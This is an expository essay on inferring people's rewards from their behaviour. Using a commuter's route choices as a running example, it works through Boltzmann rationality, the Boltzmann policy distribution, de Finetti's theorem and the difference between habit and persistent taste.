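# Consistency of human behaviour over time, and what past actions reveal about future ones in reward inference

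## Inferring what people want from what they do

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from their recorded behaviour. The main technical method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and searches for the objective behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a numerical objective written by a programmer. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who proposed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Economists also studied the choices people make over time, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently arrived at closely related equations.

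Both fields have to take some position on how consistent people are. If a person's choices follow a lasting pattern, past choices help predict later ones and may show what the person wants. Past choices are much less informative if each choice is a separate random draw, and under some models they don't improve predictions once the person's values are known.

### Basic terms

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work each morning and can take route A, B or C. Suppose A takes 25 minutes, B takes 20 and C takes 30.

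A situation, or state, is everything about the moment that bears on the choice, such as the commuter being at her front door at eight o'clock on a dry weekday. An action is something she can do there, in this case set off along A, B or C. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, on dry days she might take A nine times in ten and otherwise B, and on wet days always B. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as A on a dry Monday, A on a dry Tuesday and B on a wet Wednesday. An observer sees only trajectories and has to infer the policy that produced them.

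A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, reflecting how much a person values it. If the commuter cares only about time, the reward can be the number of minutes with a minus sign, so the routes have rewards of −25, −20 and −30. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so four mornings on route A have a return of −100. Often the sum gives less weight to later rewards, which is called discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second morning's reward is multiplied by 0.9, the third's by 0.81 and the fourth's by 0.729, and the return falls in size to about −86. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a factor of 0 leaves only the immediate reward, while a factor of 1 weights all rewards equally. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which for this commuter means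 taking route B every day.

### Why anyone wants a person's reward function

One reason to infer what people want is to predict what they will do in situations that nobody has yet recorded. Gammelli and colleagues compare two ways of learning from an expert who drives across a city. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no data for a junction where the expert never drove. A robot that has instead inferred what the expert's routes have in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, can plan a sensible route through streets that are new to it. Economists need similar predictions for national policies. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and because the tax has varied little, past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax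 and then computed what those owners would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

A second reason is that many objectives are hard to write down. No one has a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a pleasant drive, but people scramble eggs and choose roads every day. The Google Maps researchers inferred a reward function from trips that people took with navigation switched on, assuming that a chosen route reflects a trade-off among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A rule that ranked driving routes by estimated travel time alone reproduced 38.9 percent of the trips exactly. Hand-designed penalties raised the figure to 42.8 percent, and the inferred reward function raised it to 49.6 percent. These results are good evidence that travellers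 in general want something besides speed, but they don't show that any one traveller makes consistent choices over time, because the trips were anonymous and the researchers fitted rewards to regions rather than to individuals.

A third reason to infer what people want is to help them get it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed a helper for players who build houses in a version of the game Minecraft. The helper does not know which house the player wants to build, so it has to infer this from the player's actions, out of more than 10^400 possibilities. In one case the helper had built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the excess. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the helper than without it, and they rated it nearly as useful as an expert human partner.

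### A model of how people choose

Behaviour alone does not determine a reward function. Our commuter may take route A because she likes it, or because she wrongly thinks it is the quickest. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's general result that many different pairs of a reward function and a way of pursuing it explain the same behaviour equally well. Anyone who infers rewards therefore needs a model of how people act on what they value, and must either assume it or learn it from cases where the reward is known.

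The commonest assumption is Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. For a single choice, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b)),

where R is the reward function, the sum runs over every available action b, and β is a number, zero or greater, that sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use this form and credit it in part to work by Luce in 1959. With β at 0.2, the commuter takes B on about 67 percent of mornings, A on 24 percent and C on 9 percent. With β at 0 she picks at random, and with β at 1 she takes B more than 99 percent of the time. Where a choice has later consequences, the return that the person can expect after each action takes the place of the immediate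 reward.

Reward inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from choices. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals β times the difference between the two rewards. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the commuter's preferences sees her take A on 24 of 100 mornings and B on 67. The logarithm of 24/67 is about −1, so the observer concludes that she rates A below B, by the equivalent of five minutes if β is 0.2. The observer has to assume a value for β because the choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the reward difference. If she had taken A nearly every morning, the observer would have concluded that she rates A well above B.

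Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust set out, the commuter always takes the route with the highest reward, but part of that reward depends on things only she knows about, such as a sore foot or a letter to post. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices look random to an outsider, with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. The hidden parts matter for consistency because a sore foot can last all week and affect her choice of route each day. The standard economic models nonetheless treat them as independent from one occasion to the next, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption that economists make for ease of computation.

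### The argument from consistency

Suppose the observer already knows that the commuter cares only about travel time and that β is 0.2. She takes route A every day from Monday to Thursday. Under the Boltzmann model, the chance that she takes B on Friday is still 67 percent and the chance that she takes A is still 24 percent, the same as on Monday morning, although four straight days of A had a chance of only about 1 in 280. Laidlaw and Dragan think this is plainly wrong as an account of people. They write that people tend to act the same way in the same situation and in similar ways in similar situations.

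1. People act by policies: what a person does in a situation comes from a rule that sets the probability of each action there.
2. Those policies are stable: the rule at work on Friday is the rule that was at work on Monday, or close to it.
3. So a person's observed actions are evidence about that person's policy.
4. So a person's observed actions should change an observer's forecast of that person's later actions.

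Premise 1 is a weak assumption, because any behaviour fits some policy if situations are described in enough detail. If the date counts as part of the situation, no situation ever recurs, and the policy can't be used to predict tomorrow's behaviour. The premise has content only once someone has specified which situations count as the same. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which Laidlaw and Dragan support with two studies from personality psychology and a list of likely causes, including consistent biases, muscle memory and limited ability to calculate.

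The step from 2 to 3 relies on an unstated premise, that the observer starts out unsure which policy the person follows. Boltzmann rationality with a known reward satisfies both stated premises, but it gives the commuter one fixed policy (67, 24 and 9 percent). The observer already knows that policy and can learn nothing more about it from past choices, just as ten heads in a row don't change the odds for a coin known to be fair. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether knowing a person's reward is enough to know their policy, and less about whether people have stable policies. Laidlaw and Dragan say that knowing the reward is not enough, and their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, spreads the observer's belief over many possible policies.

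Suppose the observer thinks the commuter is equally likely to be an A regular, who takes A nine days in ten, or a B regular, who takes it one day in ten. Before Monday, the chance that she takes A is 50 percent. After she takes A once, the odds that she is an A regular are nine to one, and the forecast that she takes A on Tuesday rises to 82 percent. After four such mornings, the forecast is just under 90 percent. These figures depend on the two candidate policies and on the assumption that she does not switch between them. If she might switch, older mornings should count for less.

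### Hume's version

Inferring motives from actions is a much older idea than the mathematics now used for it. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, section 8 of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume tried to settle the dispute about free will, partly by arguing that human conduct is as regular as the rest of nature. "The same motives always produce the same actions," he wrote. He thought experience lets us infer people's motives from their actions, expressions and gestures, and then use those motives to interpret their actions. The first step is reward inference, and the second is close to what a forecaster does with the inferred rewards.

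Hume allowed for differences of character, prejudice and opinion, for gradual change between infancy and old age, and for some people with no fixed rule of conduct. When an action looked irregular, he suspected that the observer had missed some circumstance. For example, an obliging man gives a peevish answer because he has toothache or has not had his dinner. In modern terms, the observer has described the situation in too little detail. Hume also argued that a person's character must have some uniform influence on his actions, because otherwise getting to know him could never teach us his disposition, and evidently it does.

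Hume's argument supports some regularity in individuals without measuring it, and several of his most persuasive examples are about people in general. He says that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross will not find it there an hour later. We can predict this from what people in general want, without knowing any passer-by's history. An observer who has the reward function and ignores the record of past actions is in the same position. Hume makes the stronger claim, that a person's past is evidence about that person's future, only in his remarks on individual character.

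### What exactly persists

People can be consistent in at least three ways, and a commuter who takes route A every morning, although route B is five minutes faster, could fit any of them. First, her reward may be stable. A runs through a park, and she has always thought the park worth the extra five minutes. Second, her error may be stable. She cares only about time, but a year ago somebody told her that B takes half an hour, and she has never checked. Random errors, like those in the Boltzmann model, average out over many mornings, but a systematic deviation, a departure from the best action that the same person repeats, does not. Third, her whole policy may be stable, whatever the reason for it, and she takes A now because she took it before.

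A commuter may take route A every day because she likes the park along it, because she wrongly believes B is slower, or out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice tomorrow unless something changes. If the council builds over the park, the park lover should switch to B and the misinformed commuter should stay on A. If a colleague mentions that B takes only 20 minutes, the misinformed commuter should switch instead. A creature of habit may keep walking A in both cases, so a steady pattern alone cannot show whether it reflects preference or habit. In reward inference, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that the misinformed commuter likes A, and an assistant built on that estimate would keep sending her the longer way.

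Researchers have modelled many kinds of stable error. Schwarzer and colleagues list several, including false beliefs, short-sighted planning, wrong ideas about what actions lead to, and slips that tend to come in runs. Their own method avoids choosing among these by training a network to map behaviour directly to rewards, using behaviour from tasks in which the reward is known. But the method still assumes consistency, since it is sound only if the people it is later used on err in the same ways as the people in the training data.

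A person's policy can change while their reward stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who is still finding out which films she likes and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. On their account, her tastes were fixed throughout, while her policy changed from month to month. They point out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people had assumed that the person's policy is fixed over time. A policy can also stay the same after the reward changes, as when someone keeps up a routine they no longer like.

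Premise 2 is an empirical claim, which researchers test by giving the same people the same choices again after weeks or years and computing test-retest reliability, the degree to which the two measurements agree, or by following the same people for decades in panel surveys. Studies of people who are learning, or whose tastes shift, look for cases where it fails. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences, so mathematics can determine whether they are valid under a given model of choice, and simulations and records of people playing games can measure how much the forecast improves. None of these methods, in its usual form, separates a lasting taste from a lasting habit. To do that, an observer needs records of a person's choices before and after a change in the options, the prices or the default that makes taste and habit favour different actions.

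## Formal analysis of whether history is informative

If the commuter is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows the reward, seeing the commuter take route A on four mornings does not change the forecast for Friday. A short proof shows this, and also shows which assumption the observer has to drop before past choices can count as evidence.

### Why the past cancels

Laidlaw and Dragan start from the Boltzmann rule applied to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

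P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β · [R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)]).

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action taken there. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression by its sum over every possible trajectory gives a probability. Suppose for now that the outcome of every action is certain and that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. An observer has seen everything up to the situation sₜ and wants to know the probability of each action there.

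1. The chance of an action given the history is the probability of the history followed by that action, divided by the probability of the history.
2. A return is a sum, so it splits into the reward earned before step t and the reward earned from step t onwards. The exponential of a sum is a product, so every trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β · past reward) times exp(β · future reward).
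3. All the trajectories that share this history have the same past reward. The factor exp(β · past reward) therefore appears in every term above and below the line, and it cancels.
4. What remains depends only on the present situation and on what can follow from it.

In the commuter's case, the probability of four mornings on A is 0.245 to the fourth power, or about 0.0036. The probability of those four mornings followed by B is about 0.0024. The chance of B after four mornings on A is therefore 0.0024 divided by 0.0036, or about 0.67, the same as it was on Monday.

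Step 4 leaves a single policy, which Laidlaw and Dragan call the maximum-entropy policy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how to compute it when today's action affects tomorrow's options. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, and the value of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of what its actions are worth. Only differences in reward matter, so we can fold β into the rewards and give the commuter's routes A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The value of the last morning is then log(e¹ + e² + e⁰), or about 2.41. On the morning before, that 2.41 is added to all three routes, so the probabilities stay at 24, 67 and 9 percent. The calculation for each situation uses only what can happen from there on,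 so it doesn't depend on how the person got there.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(reward), and asks which actions are likely if every step was optimal. Given the current state, the current action does not depend on the earlier variables, so he drops them.

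### The assumptions behind the result

The exponential formula usually comes from the principle of maximum entropy, and Gammelli and colleagues still teach it this way. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, such as minutes spent travelling, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, roughly the most uncertain one. The entropy of several choices taken together is highest when the choices are independent. So if average travel time is the only feature, the result will always be a model of a commuter with no tendency to repeat herself. If repetition were also a feature, the model would reproduce it. The independence result therefore reflects which features the modeller left out, and is not evidence that people choose afresh each day.

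A second assumption is that the reward determines the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the Boltzmann model as a function that maps each reward function to exactly one policy. Under perfect optimality, the reward may not determine the policy, because actions can tie. If routes A and B both took 20 minutes, a commuter who always took A and one who always took B would both be optimal, and a record of past mornings would help an observer tell them apart even if the reward were known. The paper keeps only the list of optimal actions, on the grounds that the proportions in which someone mixes tied actions normally carry no information about the reward. That is sensible for estimating rewards, but it discards information that would help predict future actions.

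If the observer doesn't know β, past choices become informative under the Boltzmann model, since a run of As suggests that the commuter chooses carelessly. But they would improve her predictions only slightly. As β falls to zero, the chance of A rises from 24 percent to one third and goes no higher, because a Boltzmann chooser never takes a worse option more often than a better one. Even after a hundred mornings of A, she would give A at most a one-in-three chance. Her predictions can change more if the reward is unknown, because she can then infer that the commuter likes A.

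The past still cancels when rewards are discounted, whether one takes the discounted formula literally or uses the backward-computed policy. Under the literal reading, the discounted rewards in the exponent matter less and less as time passes, so choices drift towards randomness. With a discount factor of 0.9, the commuter would have only a 38 percent chance of taking B by the twentieth morning. Gleave and Toyer show that matching the discounted formula to the backward-computed policy requires raising the probability of each later action to a power, and the results no longer add up to one.

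Chance outcomes cause a more serious problem. Suppose a bus gets the commuter to work in 10 minutes half the time and in 40 minutes otherwise. It takes 25 minutes on average, so it is worse than route B. If we multiply the exponential of the return by the probability of each outcome, the good outcome dominates, and with β at 0.2 the bus becomes as attractive as a journey that always takes about 13.5 minutes. Levine calls this risk-seeking behaviour and considers it undesirable in many cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same warning. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), the trajectory distribution with the most entropy may not separate into a policy and the randomness of the world. The usual remedy is maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. The backward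 calculation above uses this method. So Laidlaw and Dragan's step from the exponential formula to a single policy is exact when outcomes are certain, but when they are not, the observer should start from the policy. Earlier actions are uninformative in both cases.

### The same assumption in econometrics

Economists make the same move with the hidden parts of the reward. In the model that John Rust introduced in 1987, the full situation is a pair: a visible part s, and a list ε of hidden extras, one for each action. Rawat and Rust state the crucial assumption as a factorisation:

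p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = g(ε′ | s′) · p(s′ | s, a).

The next visible situation s′ depends only on the old visible situation and the action, and the new hidden extras ε′ depend only on s′. The old hidden extras therefore affect what happens next only through the action. The probability of a person's whole record is then a product with one factor for each choice, which makes estimation much easier. The next choice is again independent of the earlier ones given the visible situation.

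At the opposite extreme, the commuter draws her hidden extras once and keeps them for good. To an outside observer, she still has a 24 percent chance of taking A on Monday. But if she takes A on Monday, she takes it every day, because nothing in her comparison changes. The two models give the same probabilities for the first morning, but different ones for the second once Monday's choice is known. An observer who sees only one choice per person therefore cannot tell whether choices are independent over time, however many people the data cover. Rawat and Rust mention methods that allow hidden extras to persist from one period to the next, either by integrating over their possible paths, which they describe as still burdensome, or by simulating them alongside the visible data.

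### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative keeps the exponential rule and changes what it applies to. They assume that a person picks a policy π with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. This is the Boltzmann policy distribution. It serves as the observer's belief before seeing the person do anything, and Bayes' rule updates it. After a history of situations and actions,

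p(π | history) ∝ p(π) · π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁).

The update multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to each action the person took. Chance events are equally likely under every policy, so they don't affect the weights. The forecast for the next action is the average of π(aₜ | sₜ) over all policies, using the updated weights.

Given any one policy, the person's choices are still independent draws. They become dependent because the observer doesn't know which policy the person is following, and each action changes how likely the observer thinks each candidate policy is.

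The parameter β has a different meaning here than it did for trajectories, because the exponent now holds a policy's return over the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gap of five minutes every morning adds up to 50 minutes, so with β at 0.2 a policy of always taking B gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a policy of always taking A. The observer would have to cut β to 0.02 to make always taking A as plausible as taking A on a single morning is under the ordinary Boltzmann rule. A value of β estimated from single choices therefore can't be reused here without adjustment.

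### Alpha and the strength of consistency

The definition is incomplete until the observer chooses how to weight the infinitely many policies before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each situation independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. They use the symmetric version, which has a single parameter α. The density at a list (p₁, p₂, …) is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ, each raised to the power α − 1. When α is 1, every list is equally likely. When α is below 1, most of the weight goes to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, and when α is large, most goes to policies that spread their choices evenly.

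Leave reward out for a moment by setting β to zero. The forecast then has a simple form. If a person has faced the same situation n times with K options and chosen A on k of those occasions, the chance of A next time is

(k + α) / (n + K · α).

Before any choices are observed, this gives each of three routes a probability of one third, whatever α is. After four mornings on A, the probability of A is 4.2/4.6, or 0.91, when α is 0.2; 5/7, or 0.71, when α is 1; and 14/34, or 0.41, when α is 10. So α represents how consistent the observer expects people to be before watching any of them, with a lower α meaning that each observed choice carries more weight. Laidlaw and Dragan confirm that actions at different times are more informative about each other when α is lower, and they use 0.2 in most of their experiments.

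Because the Dirichlet distributions are independent, they make behaviour consistent only within the same situation, and the policy distribution links different situations only where the return does. If the commuter's choice of route has no effect on the weather, her expected return is a sum of one term for dry mornings and another for wet ones. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so her policies for dry and wet mornings are independent, and four dry mornings on A would not change the prediction of her route on a wet one. This falls short of Laidlaw and Dragan's description of people as acting in similar ways in similar situations. In one of their examples, the return does link situations. A simulated person walks round an obstacle to pick apples, and someone who has started round the right-hand side would waste steps by turning back, so a first step to the right is good evidence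 about the next few steps. Any further similarity in behaviour across situations would have to come from the neural network that approximates the distribution, or from a different starting weight.

### The route example with rewards

The forecast has no such simple formula once rewards are included, so a reduced model helps. Suppose the commuter takes one usual route on 90 percent of mornings and each of the other two on 5 percent. The observer doesn't know which route is the usual one, and assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, the ordinary Boltzmann values. This simplifies Laidlaw and Dragan's model, which allows every possible mixture of routes and uses the full discounted return. It resembles their model with a very small α, where nearly all the weight goes to policies that stick to one action.

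Before Monday the forecast for A is 0.26, the sum of 0.24 × 0.9 (A is her usual route and she takes it) and 0.76 × 0.05 (it isn't, but she takes it anyway). The first case contributes 0.22 of that 0.26, so once she takes A, the observer thinks it 85 percent likely that A is her usual route. The forecast for Tuesday is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.78. After four mornings of A it is 0.90, the highest it can go in this model. If she takes B on Friday, the forecast for the next morning is still 0.90 to two decimal places, because the observer treats the single B as a slip.

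The table compares this with independent choice. The last column repeats the calculation with the reward gaps multiplied by ten, as they would be if the observer put the discounted return over all future mornings into the exponent and kept β at 0.2.

| Mornings on A so far | Independent choice | Usual route, one morning's reward | Usual route, discounted future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
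| 1 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Chance of route A on the next morning.

In the last column, the observer begins almost certain that nobody would make a habit of a route five minutes slower than the best one. The first two mornings look like slips, and the evidence does not mostly outweigh the prior until the fourth. Both policy models' forecasts end up well above the independent one, but how fast they rise depends heavily on β, which the observer has to choose.

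An observer can also compare the models by how well each predicts a complete record. Four mornings of A have a probability of about 0.0036 under independent choice and 0.16 under the usual-route model in the third column, so that record favours the usual-route model by about 45 to one. The sequence A, B, C, B favours independent choice by about seven to one. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the commuter is thinking, but its result depends on having the reward right. Laidlaw and Dragan ran a similar comparison on recorded play from the cooking game Overcooked.

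### How the distribution is computed

A game with thousands of situations has too many policies to list and weigh one at a time. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and returns a probability for each action. Each draw of the latent vector, kept fixed across situations, gives one complete policy. In the apple-picking example, they used a vector of two numbers. After training, one number controlled which way the simulated person went round the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way they went round it on the way back. For Overcooked, they used 1,000 numbers.

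Training has to make the network's policies match the Boltzmann policy distribution. The standard measure of mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it here amounts to maximising

(average of β · J(π)) + (entropy of the network's policies).

The first term rewards policies that do well. With that term alone, the network would produce the single best policy every time. The entropy term rewards variety, but nobody can calculate it directly for a distribution over objects as complicated as policies.

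Laidlaw and Dragan get round this by rewriting the entropy. Up to a constant, it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's policies and the Dirichlet starting distribution, which a second network, the discriminator, can estimate. The discriminator is trained on policies from both sources to give high scores to those from the policy network and low scores to those from the Dirichlet distribution. An optimal discriminator's score for a policy is the logarithm of how much likelier that policy is under the network than under the Dirichlet distribution, so the average score over the network's own policies is exactly the divergence. The policy network can therefore maximise the average of β · J(π) minus the discriminator's score, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for the first part. In practice the discriminator receives only ten situations and the actions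 the policy took in them, because with more, the two sources were too easy to tell apart and training became unstable.

Forecasting a person's actions requires updating the distribution over latent vectors on what they have done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first approximates the updated distribution with a separate bell curve for each number in the vector, which is slow and can't represent a belief such as "she is either an A regular or a C regular, and nothing in between". For the second, they drew 50,000 policies from the trained network, recorded one trajectory from each, and trained a sequence model (a network that predicts the next item in a series) to predict each action from everything before it. A single policy produced each trajectory, so the early actions are evidence about the later ones, and a model that predicts well has in effect learned to do the Bayesian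 update without computing an explicit belief about policies. Both methods need only the rules of the game and the reward, with no human data beforehand.

### Choices made in blocks

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) applies the Boltzmann rule to options, which are ready-made routines lasting several steps, rather than to single actions or whole policies. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and may never consider borrowing a friend's bicycle even if that would be fastest. In one of the paper's examples, a taxi driver reaches a landmark by driving to his workplace beside it, because he knows the way there, and then going one cell west. An observer who models every turn separately may conclude that he likes the streets along the detour.

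The observer sees the turns but not the options behind them. Cundy and Filan calculate the probability of a trajectory by adding up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced it. The driver's first few turns help predict his next few because they suggest which routine he is in the middle of. Once the routine ends, he chooses the next one afresh, so earlier routines don't help predict it if the reward is known. If our commuter picked a route every Monday and kept to it until Friday, Monday's choice would tell us his route for the rest of that week but wouldn't make the following week's any easier to predict. The number of possible option sequences can grow exponentially, which makes the calculation hard in large problems.

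In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, the rule applies at two levels. A demonstrator first chooses a strategy and then the detailed movements that carry it out, with more efficient options more likely at both levels. The opening movements of a demonstration are evidence about the strategy, and therefore about the later movements. In all these models, history is informative for as long as one random choice continues to govern behaviour. That choice lasts for a single step under Boltzmann rationality, for a routine in the case of Cundy and Filan's taxi driver, and indefinitely under the Boltzmann policy distribution.

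### De Finetti's theorem

So far, the case for a lasting policy has rested on a claim about people. Bruno de Finetti's theorem gives another argument, which starts from the observer's beliefs. A sequence of choices is exchangeable if reordering the choices doesn't change its probability. For example, AAB, ABA and BAA are equally likely. The theorem states that any endless exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone drew a policy once, at the start, and made every choice independently from that policy.

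An observer who thinks the order of the commuter's dry mornings carries no information must forecast as if the commuter had one fixed, unknown policy, even if the observer has no view about what goes on in the commuter's head. Independent choice with a known reward is the special case in which the observer is already certain of the policy. The theorem does not supply the prior over policies, which has to come from somewhere else, such as the exponential rule and α. It also concerns repeated choices in one situation, so an observer who distinguishes wet mornings from dry ones has to make the assumption about order for each.

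One testable consequence of the theorem is that, under a fixed unknown policy, seeing A never makes A less likely next time. A short exchangeable sequence can break this rule. Suppose a visitor has two bus tickets, one valid only on route A and one only on route B, and uses them in random order. The orders A, B and B, A are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but after A the next trip is certain to be B. No fixed policy with independent choices can produce this pattern. The theorem does not apply because it covers only sequences that could continue forever, and this one ends after two trips.

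### When order matters

Exchangeability fails whenever early choices differ systematically from late ones, and people who are learning are the clearest case. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) describes a learner who chooses repeatedly between two options, each of which pays off with a fixed but unknown probability. If the learner starts with no opinion and updates correctly, the estimated chance that an option pays off is

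(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

This is the Dirichlet forecast above with α at 1 and two possible outcomes. The learner estimates the options in the same way an observer could estimate the learner. Suppose the commuter is new in town, has two routes, and counts a morning as a success if she arrives on time. She tries A and is late. Her estimate for A falls from one half to one third while her estimate for B stays at one half, so if she takes the route with the higher estimate, she switches to B. If B gets her there on time, its estimate rises to two thirds, and she keeps taking it as long as it keeps doing well. A record of one A followed by nine Bs is then quite likely, while a record of nine Bs followed by one A has a different explanation, perhaps that B has started to fail. An observer who only counts the routes would treat the two records alike.

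Economists deal with this by widening what counts as the situation. Rawat and Rust note that a model of someone who learns by doing has to include the person's current beliefs in the situation and let them change with experience. The next choice then depends on the past only through those beliefs, so the cancelling argument applies again. However, an observer can't see the beliefs directly. Working them out under an assumed learning rule requires knowing which mornings ended late, not just which routes the person took.

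Fatigue also makes order matter. A player may slip more often near the end of a long session than at the start, so ten slips in the last ten minutes are a worse sign for the next minute than ten slips spread over three hours. Including the time since the session began in the description of the situation may restore exchangeability among moments of equal tiredness, but it leaves fewer comparable choices to learn from. If a person's policy drifts for unobservable reasons, the observer needs a model of the change itself.

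Habit formation usually breaks exchangeability too. Suppose the commuter picks her first route at random, then each day repeats yesterday's route with probability 80 percent and takes each of the other two with probability 10 percent. The sequence A, A, B then has a probability of about 0.027, while the reordered sequence A, B, A has a probability of about 0.003. An observer who saw enough mornings could detect this habit from the order alone. Treating yesterday's route as part of today's situation would make the habit a fixed policy.

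One kind of habit formation leaves no such trace. Imagine an urn holding one ball for each route. Every morning the commuter draws a ball at random, takes that route, and puts the ball back with a new ball of the same kind. If she draws A on the first four mornings, the chance of A on those mornings is 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, and on the fifth it is 5/7. The Dirichlet formula with α at 1 gives the same forecasts, for this and every other sequence of routes. But in the Dirichlet model she had a settled policy before the first morning and the observer gradually discovers it, while in the urn model she starts with no policy and each choice helps to create one. In the terms of reward inference, the first commuter has a lasting disposition, which could be a persistent taste, and the second has pure inertia. No record of free choices, however long, can distinguish them. The predictions differ only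 if someone else chooses for her, for example by assigning her to route A for the first week. The urn would then hold five extra balls for A, one for each working day, and she would be more likely to take A afterwards, whereas a commuter with a settled policy would go back to choosing as she would have anyway.

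## Formal limits on reading preferences from consistent behaviour

Under the Boltzmann model, past choices carry information about future ones unless the observer already knows the reward. Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about the commuter's reward. Under "speed", routes A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 0, as before. Under "scenery", A is worth 3 because of the park, and B and C are still worth 2 and 0. The observer gives speed a probability of 0.9 and scenery 0.1, and still assumes that the commuter makes a fresh choice every morning.

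The chance of A each morning is 0.245 under the speed hypothesis and 0.705 under the scenery hypothesis, so each A multiplies the odds on scenery by about 2.9. Four A choices multiply the odds by 69, from 1:9 to nearly 8:1. The probability of scenery is now 0.88, so the forecast for A on Friday is 0.88 × 0.705 + 0.12 × 0.245, or 0.65, up from 0.29 before Monday.

Anyone who infers rewards already treats past choices as evidence, whatever they believe about habits. The forecast rises less than in the usual-route model, where it reached 0.90 after the same four mornings, because someone who values A at 3 still takes B about a quarter of the time. If the person kept choosing A for a month, the observer would do better to add the hypothesis that A is worth more than 3.

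### The same commuter in a new town

Explaining past choices by habit or by preference leads to different predictions when the options change. Suppose the commuter moves to a town with two routes to work. One is slow and scenic, worth 1 under the speed reward and 3 under the scenery reward. The other is fast and plain, worth 2 under both. If she cares only about speed and took A out of habit, the chance that she takes the scenic route is 0.27. An observer who carries over the updated beliefs about her reward would put that chance at 0.68.

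There are also cases in between. The update to 0.88 counted four mornings as four separate choices, but she may have chosen once, on Monday, and repeated herself since. The record then contains one choice, and the probability of scenery is only 0.24. Or a colleague may have walked her along A on her first day and she never thought about it again, in which case the record contains no choice of hers.

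| How the four mornings on A came about | Chance that she values scenery | Chance of the scenic route in the new town |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, in someone known to care only about speed | 0 | 0.27 |
| Habit that began for reasons unrelated to her tastes | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| One free choice on Monday, repeated since | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Four fresh choices | 0.88 | 0.68 |

An assistant that chose her route by average reward would send her the scenic way in the last case, where the scenic route averages 2.8 and the fast route 2. It would send her the fast way in the other three. Whichever route it wrongly picks, she loses one unit of reward, equivalent to five minutes, every day.

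### Inertia and persistent taste

Economists met the same problem in records of jobs and accidents. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, considers two explanations for why people who have been through an event, such as a spell of unemployment, are more likely than others to go through it again. The event may have changed their preferences, prices or options, which he calls true state dependence and which corresponds to inertia. Or these people may have differed from the rest all along in ways nobody measured. The distinction matters for policy because a short-term job scheme has lasting benefits if unemployment itself makes people less employable, but none if the unemployed were always different.

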